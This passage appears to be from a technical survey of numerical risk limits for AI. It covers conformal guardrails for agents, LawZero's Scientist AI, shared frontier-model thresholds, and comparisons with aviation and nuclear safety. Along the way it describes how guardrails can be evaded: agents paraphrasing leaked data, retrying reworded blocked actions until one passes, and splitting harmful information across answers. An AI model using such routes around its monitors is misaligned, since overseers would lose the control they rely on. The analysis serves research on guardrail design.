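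These leaks were easy to trace because the private data kept its identifier or exact wording. When Yu and colleagues hid both from the guardrail, it missed every leak. An agent that paraphrases a private document before sending it might get past G-CARB in the same way.

### DreamGuard: a budget for false alarms

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, also calibrate on whole episodes, but only safe ones. Their guardrail uses a small world model to predict how the situation will develop after the proposed action. It uses this prediction to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over the episode. It interrupts the agent if the immediate danger score or a combination of the two scores is too high.

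To set the threshold on the combined score, Lin and colleagues record the highest score in each safe calibration episode. With 99 episodes and a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these values. If the next safe episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, its chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. They set the threshold for immediate danger the same way, with a stricter budget.

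Meeting the guardrail's budget does not limit harm. If harmful episodes scored no higher than safe ones, the guardrail would miss about 95% of the harmful ones and still meet its budget. Harm depends on how well the scores distinguish the two kinds of episode, which developers have to measure separately.

Lin and colleagues calibrated on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up slowly, and used the same thresholds on three others:

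| Benchmark | Safe episodes with a false alarm | Unsafe episodes detected |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| ASSE-Security | 9.8% | 77.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| AgentDojo | 29.4% | 76.9% |

The SafetyDrift test set seems very small. Every false-alarm rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/27, so 3.7% is probably one false alarm in 27 safe episodes. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate would then be about 16%. On the other benchmarks, the episodes were not exchangeable with the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate was as high as 29.4%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might need recalibrating with local data.

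DreamGuard also ran alongside a live agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The safety rate on the unsafe cases rose from 18.75% without a guardrail to 72.92% with DreamGuard, and the agent completed 47 harmless tasks instead of 49. The false-alarm budget for this test was 60%. Few users would tolerate that rate, so the budget seems to have been a tuning setting rather than a limit on acceptable false alarms.

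### One log, three thresholds

The same 5% can lead to very different thresholds, depending on what it limits. Suppose a log has 199 episodes of ten steps each. In 20 of them one step does harm, and the other 179 are safe. Replaying the log gives:

| C | Harmful episodes in which the harm occurs | Safe episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 2 |
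| 1.0 (no blocking) | 20 | 0 |

- A step budget like CORA's allows C = 1.0. Even with no blocking, the test gives (20 + 1) ÷ 1,991, or about 1%.
- An episode budget like CARB's requires C = 0.4, where the test gives (8 + 1) ÷ 200 = 4.5%. At C = 0.6 it gives 7%.
- A false-alarm budget like DreamGuard's leads to C = 0.6, the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within 5%: (7 + 1) ÷ 180 is about 4.4%. The guardrail then lets harm happen in 13 of the 20 harmful episodes.

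The thresholds also respond differently to a rise in attacks. If 40 of the 199 episodes were harmful, with the same spread of scores, the episode budget would require C = 0.2. The false-alarm threshold would stay at 0.6 because it depends only on safe episodes. A team that wants to limit harm and keep the agent useful could set C from the episode budget, then check the false-alarm rate at that threshold. Here, C = 0.4 stops 17% of safe episodes. If that is too many, the team needs a better scorer or a larger budget.

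### Steps that depend on each other

CORA's calibration treats 1,075 steps as 1,075 separate cases, but steps from the same episode tend to go right or wrong together. Suppose a developer calibrates on 200 steps, from ten episodes of 20 steps each, and that in one of every 20 episodes, every step does harm and the Guardian fails to notice. There is a 60% chance that the calibration set includes no such episode. The developer would then find no harm, and the test would approve blocking nothing under a harm budget of 0.5%, although 5% of future steps will do harm. Averaged over many calibration sets, the harm rate would be at least 3%, six times the budget.

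Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of an episode together when they split their data into training, calibration and test sets, and they argue that this mitigates the dependence. It does keep near-copies of the calibration steps out of the test set, which makes the test fairer. But the formula still counts every step as a separate case. Feng and colleagues list better methods for long sequences as future work.

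*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call. It acknowledges that using several items from one episode can overstate the effective sample size. It mentions using one item per episode as a conservative alternative, but doesn't do this for the main results.

CARB avoids the problem by counting each episode once, which leaves fewer cases. With 492 calibration episodes, it can't support a budget below about 0.2%. Episodes can also resemble one another, for instance if they share a task or an attack. Yu and colleagues handle this on AgentDojo by randomly assigning episodes to calibration and test sets. Their guarantee then holds even when episodes are similar, but only for the rest of the same collection, not for new tasks.

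### What agents do after a block

An agent may try again after an action fails. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail that gave no reasons for its refusals, and one small model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 distinct actions. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a guardrail that gave the agent no usable guidance and so blocked 50 calls in a row.

Repeating blocked calls makes a step budget easier to meet without making the agent safer. If an agent makes 20 proposals and one of them does harm, the harm rate per proposed step is 5%. If it also repeats a blocked call 50 times, the rate drops to 1.4%, because every blocked call counts as a loss of 0. Retries can also get a harmful action past the threshold. If each rewording of the action has an independent 10% chance of scoring below C, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts will get through.

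Feedback helps reduce the repetition. When the *LEANGUARD* guardrail explained its refusals, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, such as by first getting the user's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. *OSGuard* (2026) also returns feedback to the agent and sets a fixed limit on retries.

But feedback changes what the agent does next, so a log recorded without feedback doesn't represent the agent in use. This affects CORA, whose Diagnostician can prompt the agent to reflect and continue. Yu and colleagues prove that replay matches live operation if the guardrail does nothing until the first block and then ends the episode. They note that warnings, edited prompts or retries before that point break the match. In a live check with 64 episodes, the guardrail's decisions agreed with a recalculation for all 135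 proposals. The guardrail let harm occur in one of the 48 episodes with an attack and stopped 7 of the 16 without one. They treat this only as a check that the software works, and they did not evaluate what happens after a human takes over.

For a guardrail that gives feedback, developers would have to record calibration episodes with the guardrail switched on. Each threshold could then send the agent down a different path, so a higher C might reduce harm, and ordinary conformal risk control would no longer apply. Developers could instead run fresh episodes at each threshold and use Learn then Test, which would still apply. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from an agent already known to be safe to calculate how far a new agent may depart from its behaviour within a declared budget. This method accounts for changed behaviour directly, but it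 requires a safe agent to start from.

### When the harm labels are wrong

If the labels miss one in five harmful actions, a measured harm rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%, and more calibration data with the same fault will not reveal the error.

CORA's labels are based on the current step alone. Feng and colleagues chose this to keep information about later steps out of the Guardian's training, and they wrote their benchmark tasks so that the harmful step can be identified by itself. As a result, the benchmark can't show how CORA handles harm that builds up over several steps, like the leaked certificate. For automatic testing, they use a language model as a judge. For two of the three kinds of harm, they tell it to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient, which probably makes it miss some harm. They report "high concordance" between the judge and human labels but give no figure.

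CARB's ledger can detect harm across steps, but it relies on fixed rules and exact matches, so, like the graph, it can miss a paraphrased leak. Yu and colleagues say that nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors and that their guarantee covers only declared events.

Lin and colleagues did the most checking. On the three benchmarks without step labels, two people reviewed where the first dangerous step occurred. They agreed on the exact step in 80% to 88% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. DreamGuard's thresholds depend only on which episodes count as safe, so disagreement about the exact step doesn't affect them. But a harmful episode mislabelled as safe can raise them. If five of the 99 "safe" calibration episodes were really harmful and had the five highest scores, the 95th value would be the score of a harmful episode. The guardrail would miss any danger that scored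 below that value.

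## Per-answer and whole-deployment limits in LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero's proposed Scientist AI has one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment, much as an agent's developers can limit harm per step or per task. Both limits restrict how much the system can raise the risk of harm above what it would be if the system stayed silent.

The system is built around a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues aim to train the predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which in effect averages over all theories, weighting each by its posterior probability. Unlike the worst-case guardrail in the slot-machine experiment, this design has no plausibility threshold α.

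The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "someone uses the system's answers to make a toxin". Before the system releases an answer, its guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer goes out and if the system instead returns only a symbol meaning "no prediction". If releasing the answer raises the probability by a set amount or more, the system withholds it. The paper calls this amount α, but we call it g because it is unrelated to the plausibility threshold.

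### What a rise in log-odds measures

The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail calculates

rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if silent,

and treats a negative result as zero. It withholds the answer if the rise is at least g. At g = 0, the system would never answer, because even a harmless answer has a rise of zero and so reaches the limit.

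A rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so the answer multiplies the risk by about the same factor.

| Probability of H if silent | If released | Rise | Added probability | Verdict at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 | 0.000000009 | Withhold |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 0.001 | Release |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Release |

The rule withholds the first answer and releases the third, although the third adds about 11 million times as much probability of harm.

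In practice, the guardrail might miss a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to between ε and 1 − ε before taking logarithms. They don't give a value for ε, but if it is 10⁻⁶, both probabilities become 10⁻⁶, the calculated rise is zero, and the system releases the answer. With the same ε and g = 1, an answer could raise the risk from one in a billion to 2.7 in a million and still pass. The predictor also outputs probabilities to a fixed number of binary digits, and it needs about 30 to represent one in a billion.

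### From one answer to a whole deployment

The second limit, A_safe, caps how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers. If the deployment may at most double the odds, A_safe is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the rises were additive, about seven releases at g = 0.1 would use up this limit, and 10,000 releases would require g of about 0.00007.

Most answers presumably have almost no effect on H, so a running total of the estimated rises would allow many more answers than a fixed g designed for the worst case. Bengio and colleagues mention both approaches but leave the details to future work, including whether the total should reset after each episode.

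But the combined rise from several answers can exceed the sum of their individual rises. Suppose a poisoner lacks one fact, and two different answers both contain it. The guardrail measures the effect of each answer while leaving the rule for all other queries unchanged, and the paper makes accounting for past queries optional. Withholding one answer makes no difference if the system will release the other anyway. Both answers can therefore have a rise of zero and pass, even though releasing them gives the poisoner the fact he needs.

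Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to show, for each deployment, how its limit on single answers relates to its overall limit. One way to do this, which is not in the paper, is to have the guardrail instead compare the risk of releasing an answer and then staying silent with the risk of staying silent from now on. Releasing the first of the poisoner's two answers would then raise the risk a lot, so the system would withhold it.

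This comparison also makes the total easy to bound. Let L₀ be the log-odds of H if the system never answers, and let Lₖ be the log-odds if it handles the first k queries under the guardrail and then falls silent. Over N queries, the total rise is

(L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (L_N − L_{N−1}) = L_N − L₀.

If the predictor's estimates are right, each term in brackets is less than g, so the total is less than N × g. Setting g = A_safe ÷ N then keeps the deployment within its limit. The developers would have to fix N in advance, and g would be tiny for a popular service.

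A_safe itself is a value judgment. Designers who already have a risk budget r, stated as the probability of H that the deployment may add, can convert it if they know p₀, the probability of H without the system's answers:

A_safe = log-odds of (p₀ + r) − log-odds of p₀.

For r = 0.0005, A_safe is about 6.2 if p₀ is 0.000001, 0.41 if p₀ is 0.001, and 0.006 if p₀ is 0.1. The same budget can therefore give limits that differ by a factor of about 1,000. Designers who don't know the background risk can still choose A_safe, but they won't know how much harm it permits.

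### A margin for the predictor's errors

The guardrail has only the predictor's estimates, so g must be low enough to allow for their errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a margin in terms of plain probability. If the predictor's estimate is within δ of the true posterior and more than δ below a limit, the posterior is below the limit too.

This margin allows large errors in log-odds when the estimate is near zero. If δ is 0.001, an estimate of 0.5 is off by at most 0.004 units of log-odds, but an estimate of 10⁻⁹ could correspond to a posterior of 0.001, which is almost 14 units higher.

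A margin for g has to be in log-odds. If each of the two estimates can be off by m, the rise can be off by 2m. To enforce a true limit of 0.1 when m is 0.03, the designers would have to set g to 0.04. If m is 0.05, g falls to zero and the system never answers. Even an m of 0.05 requires knowing the odds of H to within about 5%, which seems out of reach for something like an engineered pandemic. Errors also accumulate in a running total. If the predictor underestimates every rise by 0.0001, the total after 10,000 answers is too low by 1, which is more than the whole limit of 0.69.

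One advantage of relative limits is that errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. If the predictor puts both probabilities ten times too low and both are small, the relative rise hardly changes. The same error could make a fixed harm threshold C useless. But the error doesn't cancel if the predictor fails to see how a particular answer would help someone do harm.

The comparison also requires the predictor to distinguish causes from correlations. If earlier AI systems mostly refused suspicious users, the records would show more harm after refusals than after answers. A predictor that mistook this correlation for causation would conclude that refusing is more dangerous than answering. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about LawZero's 2025 proposal, argues that no system can find the correct causal model without either causal assumptions or the ability to act.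 The post doesn't discuss thresholds, but if its argument is right, both estimates of harm are in doubt.

One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects. The 2026 design uses this assumption. Bengio and colleagues also suggest staging small cases in which releasing a prediction changes what happens, then adding the results to the training data. This should help with everyday effects, but researchers can't stage a catastrophe to see which answers contribute to it.

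In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the predictor could also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. A margin based on typical errors wouldn't stop an agent that looks for proposals the guardrail misjudges, because the agent would pick the cases with the largest errors. The paper's plans for future work include a threshold that adapts to the estimated error.

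### Why the safety theorem doesn't set the limits

The paper's main theorem is about whether training will produce a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose guarded deployment would exceed A_safe. Imagine grouping randomly initialised predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior. The theorem is that, at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ (largest dangerous share in any group) × (largest factor by which training raises that share).

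If the largest share were one in a billion and training could raise it a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in ten million.

Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, where the guardrail must misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each user. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%, so the tiny figure depends almost entirely on independence.

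They also expect training to raise the share very little, because it never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. This is a reasonable argument against a large factor, but it doesn't establish the factor's size. Neither quantity in the bound can be calculated directly in practice.

The theorem takes g and A_safe as given and doesn't determine which combination is best. A lower A_safe allows less harm, but it also classes more predictors as dangerous, which usually weakens the bound. The theorem also doesn't show that g is strict enough, since even a perfect predictor could exceed A_safe by releasing many answers that each stay just below g. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that this doesn't happen. They need the same assumption for the simpler result that, with enough computing power, the deployment becomes as safe as one guarded by the exact posterior.

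LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. It also says the case does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. If a poisoner asks the system for help, the public's protection depends on the accuracy of the guardrail's two estimates.

### When silence is dangerous

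The design assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding an answer is itself risky.

Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom they have just eaten is poisonous. If H is "this person dies of poisoning", the guardrail can handle the question well, because an answer that sends the person to hospital lowers the probability of H. The rise in probability therefore counts as zero, and the system releases the answer.

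If H leaves out the harm of withholding an answer, the threshold g can block answers that would prevent harm. For example, if H covers only the making of toxins, the rise for a doctor's question about treating a toxin's victims may exceed g, and the calculation leaves out the patient who dies without the answer. A margin for error makes this worse, because it lowers g and so blocks more answers. For systems that act, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action, since stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing it.

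*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the general point that a guardrail could stop every unsafe output and still create risk through what it excludes. It proves that if no algorithm can decide whether an output violates a policy, blocking every forbidden output also means blocking infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, so a designer can't use it to estimate how often answers will be withheld at a given g.

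Designers could widen H to include harms from not answering. But a single event doesn't separate mild harms from severe ones, so they may do better to assign each harm a severity and compare the expected harm of answering with that of not answering, as in the treatment-threshold calculation.

### Relative or absolute limits

In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm. LawZero calls 30% "clearly much too high", and the system withholds the answer.

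This is an absolute judgment, since the example gives no figure for the risk if the system stays silent. If that risk is 1%, the rise is 3.7 and the system also withholds the answer under a limit of g = 1. But if the user would probably go ahead anyway and the risk is already 25%, the rise is 0.25 and the system releases the answer. Bengio also spoke in absolute terms when he told 80,000 Hours that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly was unacceptable to him.

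An absolute limit can apply either to the total probability of harm after release, like the harm threshold C, or to the probability that the answer adds. The three rules often disagree:

| Probability of H, silent → released | Rise below 1 | Total at most 0.01 | Added at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ → 10⁻⁸ | Release: no | Release: yes | Release: yes |
| 0.02 → 0.0205 | Release: yes | Release: no | Release: yes |
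| 0.5 → 0.6 | Release: yes | Release: no | Release: no |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | Release: yes | Release: no | Release: yes |

A limit on total risk works well when nearly all the risk comes from the action itself, as with deleting a folder. When the background risk is high, the limit blocks answers that barely change the risk, and even answers that reduce it.

A limit on added probability suits cases where designers can quantify how bad H is. If an answer is worth b and H causes a loss of L, the system should release the answer when L × the added probability is less than b. At g = 1, the log-odds rule withholds the answer in the first row and releases the one in the third. No choice of L would produce that result for answers of equal value, so the expected loss from H can't justify the log-odds rule.

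The case for a limit on relative risk has to be that it works without a reliable figure for the background risk. This matters most for rare catastrophes, where a predictor may be able to estimate that an answer makes an attack ten times as likely, but not whether the background risk is one in a billion or one in a million. For common harms, the background risk is easier to measure and small relative increases can hurt many people, so a limit on added probability is better.

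A designer could also use both limits and withhold any answer that breaks either one. With the limits in the table, the system would withhold the answers in the first and third rows and release the other two. It would still withhold an answer that raised a risk from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴, unless the designer set ε to the level below which even a tenfold increase doesn't matter.

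## Common risk limits proposed for frontier AI models

LawZero leaves the risk limit for a whole deployment to its designers' judgement. If every developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) does the same, a company with a strict limit may lose business to one with a loose limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum limits that all developers would share, though any company could set stricter ones. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, but compares estimated harm with a budget only for cyberattacks.

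### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Their starting quantity is expected harm per year. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

AI can raise any of the three factors. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to attacks by states. Then they estimate how much harm would increase if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

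Take ransomware attacks on large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and suppose that the model adds another 10%. The added attempts succeed 60% of the time, and each success costs $4 million:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. The other inputs are mostly assumptions. The same calculation for all ten types gives:

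| Type of attack | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $26.40 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18.00 billion |
| Attacks by the most skilled groups and states | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.90 billion |

With a risk budget r of $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access would allow.

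The $1 billion comes from SB 53, a California law that defines a catastrophic risk partly by that amount of damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is a yearly total, made up largely of small incidents, and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. The law also doesn't set $1 billion a year as an acceptable level of expected harm, so someone still has to choose the budget.

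### How the conditions of release change the result

The same model does more harm if more attackers can use it, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
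| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Below $0.01 billion |

For vetted customers, the factor is lowest for unskilled attackers, who rarely pass identity checks, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

Nobody has measured these factors, and the conclusion about vetted access depends on them. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting leaves 0.9% of the exposure to ransomware and data theft at large companies. If vetting left 5%, the added harm would be about $1.05 billion, just over the budget.

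The conclusion about public access is more robust. Their model leaves out AI's benefits for defenders, but even if those cancelled all the added harm in the first two rows of the attack table, $18.25 billion in added harm would remain. Multiplying the chances of completing each phase of an attack gives a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the remainder to about $2.8 billion. It falls below the budget, to about $0.55 billion, only if we also use the lowest figure for current cybercrime.

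### A trigger that doesn't come from the budget

Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler rule, under which a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing allowance. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts, would have needed them under this rule. GPT-5.5 did trigger safeguards under OpenAI's policy, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

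The rule requires the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't, because a single success is enough to put the bound above zero. The test can also miss a dangerous model, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

The trigger doesn't follow from the $1 billion budget either. If a model never completed the simulated attack, the calculation would still give $49.9 billion of added harm, because most of the total comes from simpler crimes. So the budget would restrict public access to that model too. Anterola and colleagues defend the trigger on separate grounds, arguing that it marks the point where a model gains a new capability.

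### Why they give no biological limit

The estimate for biological weapons uses the same formula but counts casualties instead of dollars. It divides an attack into stages and multiplies the chances of completing each one, given success in the earlier stages. If AI raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 0.5 to 1, the overall chance doubles, but it stays small if the physical stages remain very difficult.

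Some stages have several possible routes, so the chance of completing them is higher than an estimate for any single route. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. AI-assisted design tools and laboratory automation may also weaken the physical barriers.

The inputs are hard to quantify because sophisticated modern attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often the attacks succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

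Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future limit that would apply if AI raised an attack's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the increase concentrated in the hardest stages. Anthropic's trials found that two of its models improved participants' written protocols by factors of 1.82 and 1.97. The samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a later model did slightly worse. The trials can't show how close any model is to doubling an actual attack's chance of success.

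### A speed limit for automated AI research

AI that automates AI research could worsen many other risks by leaving less time to prepare for each new model. But it has no single route to harm and no historical precedent, so Anterola and colleagues don't estimate its expected harm. Instead, they look in developers' existing policies for an implied limit on the rate of progress.

OpenAI's policy sets its threshold at five times the 2024 rate of progress for "several months". Anthropic's refers to two years' worth of progress in one year. If "several months" means three, both allow the same amount of extra progress:

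OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 extra year

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year

Google DeepMind's policy mentions progress "substantially accelerating" without giving a number. The proposed common limit is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of this index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and below the limit of five times.

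However, the two policies are equivalent only at these speeds and durations. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the proposed limit. A cap on accumulated extra progress would limit this. On that measure, Mythos Preview represents about 0.6 extra years of progress.

The index also can't show whether faster progress comes from automated research or from another cause, such as more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress deserves attention whatever its cause. Their limit is still not a risk budget, because nobody has estimated how much harm a fivefold acceleration would do.

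### What developers say they will tolerate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The highest score for defining how much risk a company would tolerate was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%.

No company specified an acceptable probability for a given severity of harm. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says whether it would accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of such harm. This comparison covers only what companies have written down, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

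For its later *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The grades use a different scale from the 2025 scores, so they don't show whether the policies improved. The report found that thresholds were still "rarely quantitative", and that all four companies had weakened earlier commitments to pause development.

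According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI and the AI company Magic set thresholds by benchmark scores. A threshold of 50% on a hacking test, for example, is easy to check, but it doesn't limit harm unless someone estimates how much harm a model with that score would do.

Verbal thresholds can be hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic thought many models would already cross its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons under a literal reading. Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

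Another common approach is to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers choose different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, small increases can accumulate. Suppose each developer's limit allows it to add 10% to the existing risk. If five developers release models in turn and each adds the full 10%, the total risk rises by 61%.

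### How aviation and nuclear power set their limits

Aviation's limit for a failure that could cause a catastrophic accident is one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the reasoning. Past accident rates, with a tenth of accidents blamed on aircraft systems, gave about four system-related accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to improve on this, so they set a target of less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target among them:

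(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

According to Sofema Aviation Services' (2024) summary of the European guidance, such a failure should not be expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, says that an average person living near a plant should have a risk of dying soon after a reactor accident that is at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. If the risk from other accidents is 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC applies the same 0.1% limit to cancer deaths, compared with the cancer risk from all other causes. It reasoned that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity, and should add little to the risks people already face.

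This is also a relative limit, but its baseline excludes reactor accidents. A more dangerous reactor therefore can't raise the limit for the next one, which could happen if the baseline were the risk from other companies' reactors.

Neither industry can check such small probabilities just by waiting for accidents. By the calculation used for held-out error bounds, confirming a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If one system fails once in 10,000 hours and its independent backup once in 100,000, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This estimate can be far too low if the two systems share a weakness, so engineers also need to check their assumptions. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers how to calculate average probabilities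 per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data.

Nuclear engineers use a similar method, called probabilistic risk assessment. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, two major investigations recommended using it more widely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later applied improved versions to five American plants in a study published in 1991. The commission calls that study a "significant turning point".

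Some of what made these limits checkable also exists for AI. Cybersecurity researchers have incident records and can run the same simulated attack on each new model. But they have no agreed unit of exposure comparable to the flight hour, and no measured failure rates for most safeguards. Attackers also adapt, and a method that defeats one copy of a model usually works on every other copy. Biological attacks have almost no record comparable to the accident record that aviation started from.

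### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must:

- estimate the probability and severity of each major risk
- define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached
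- explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable
- leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail
- go ahead with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable.

If the risks are too high, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't set a common risk budget, and it lets developers describe a risk as "moderate" instead of estimating a percentage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set it in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying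 rules, for example by recalling models.

### Are weak estimates good enough for a limit?

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. A published limit also makes any later weakening visible, and it implies a price for harm that people can debate.

The main objection to a precise limit is that it is little use if the risk estimate compared with it could be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer could also choose inputs that give the answer it wants. In the cyber calculation, changing one unmeasured factor from 0.9% to 5% reverses the conclusion about vetted access. More testing may not resolve the uncertainty, because showing that a risk is within a very small budget can require millions of labelled cases.

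One reply is to use risk estimates to set capability thresholds rather than to decide each release directly. Anterola and colleagues take this approach from earlier work by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. Any error in the estimate would still carry over to the threshold, but experts could debate the threshold before a company had a finished model to sell.

A limit can be set before good estimates exist, and can give people a reason to improve them. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, five years before it published its study of five nuclear plants. Estimates for cyberattacks could improve in the same way, because incident reports and audits of safeguards could replace many of the assumptions. Estimates for biological weapons would be harder to improve, because the data that would best test them could come only from real attacks.

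Critics may also doubt that companies would respect a strict limit when competitors don't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's revised safety policy, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. A common limit would remove some of the competitive pressure, but only if someone enforced it. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own policies but not for missing a shared standard, which gives them a reason to promise little.

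On present evidence, numerical limits are most useful when a wide range of plausible inputs leads to the same verdict, as with public access to a model like Mythos Preview. When the verdict depends on a guess, as with vetted access, the number is better used to decide what auditors should measure first.

### One model in two settings

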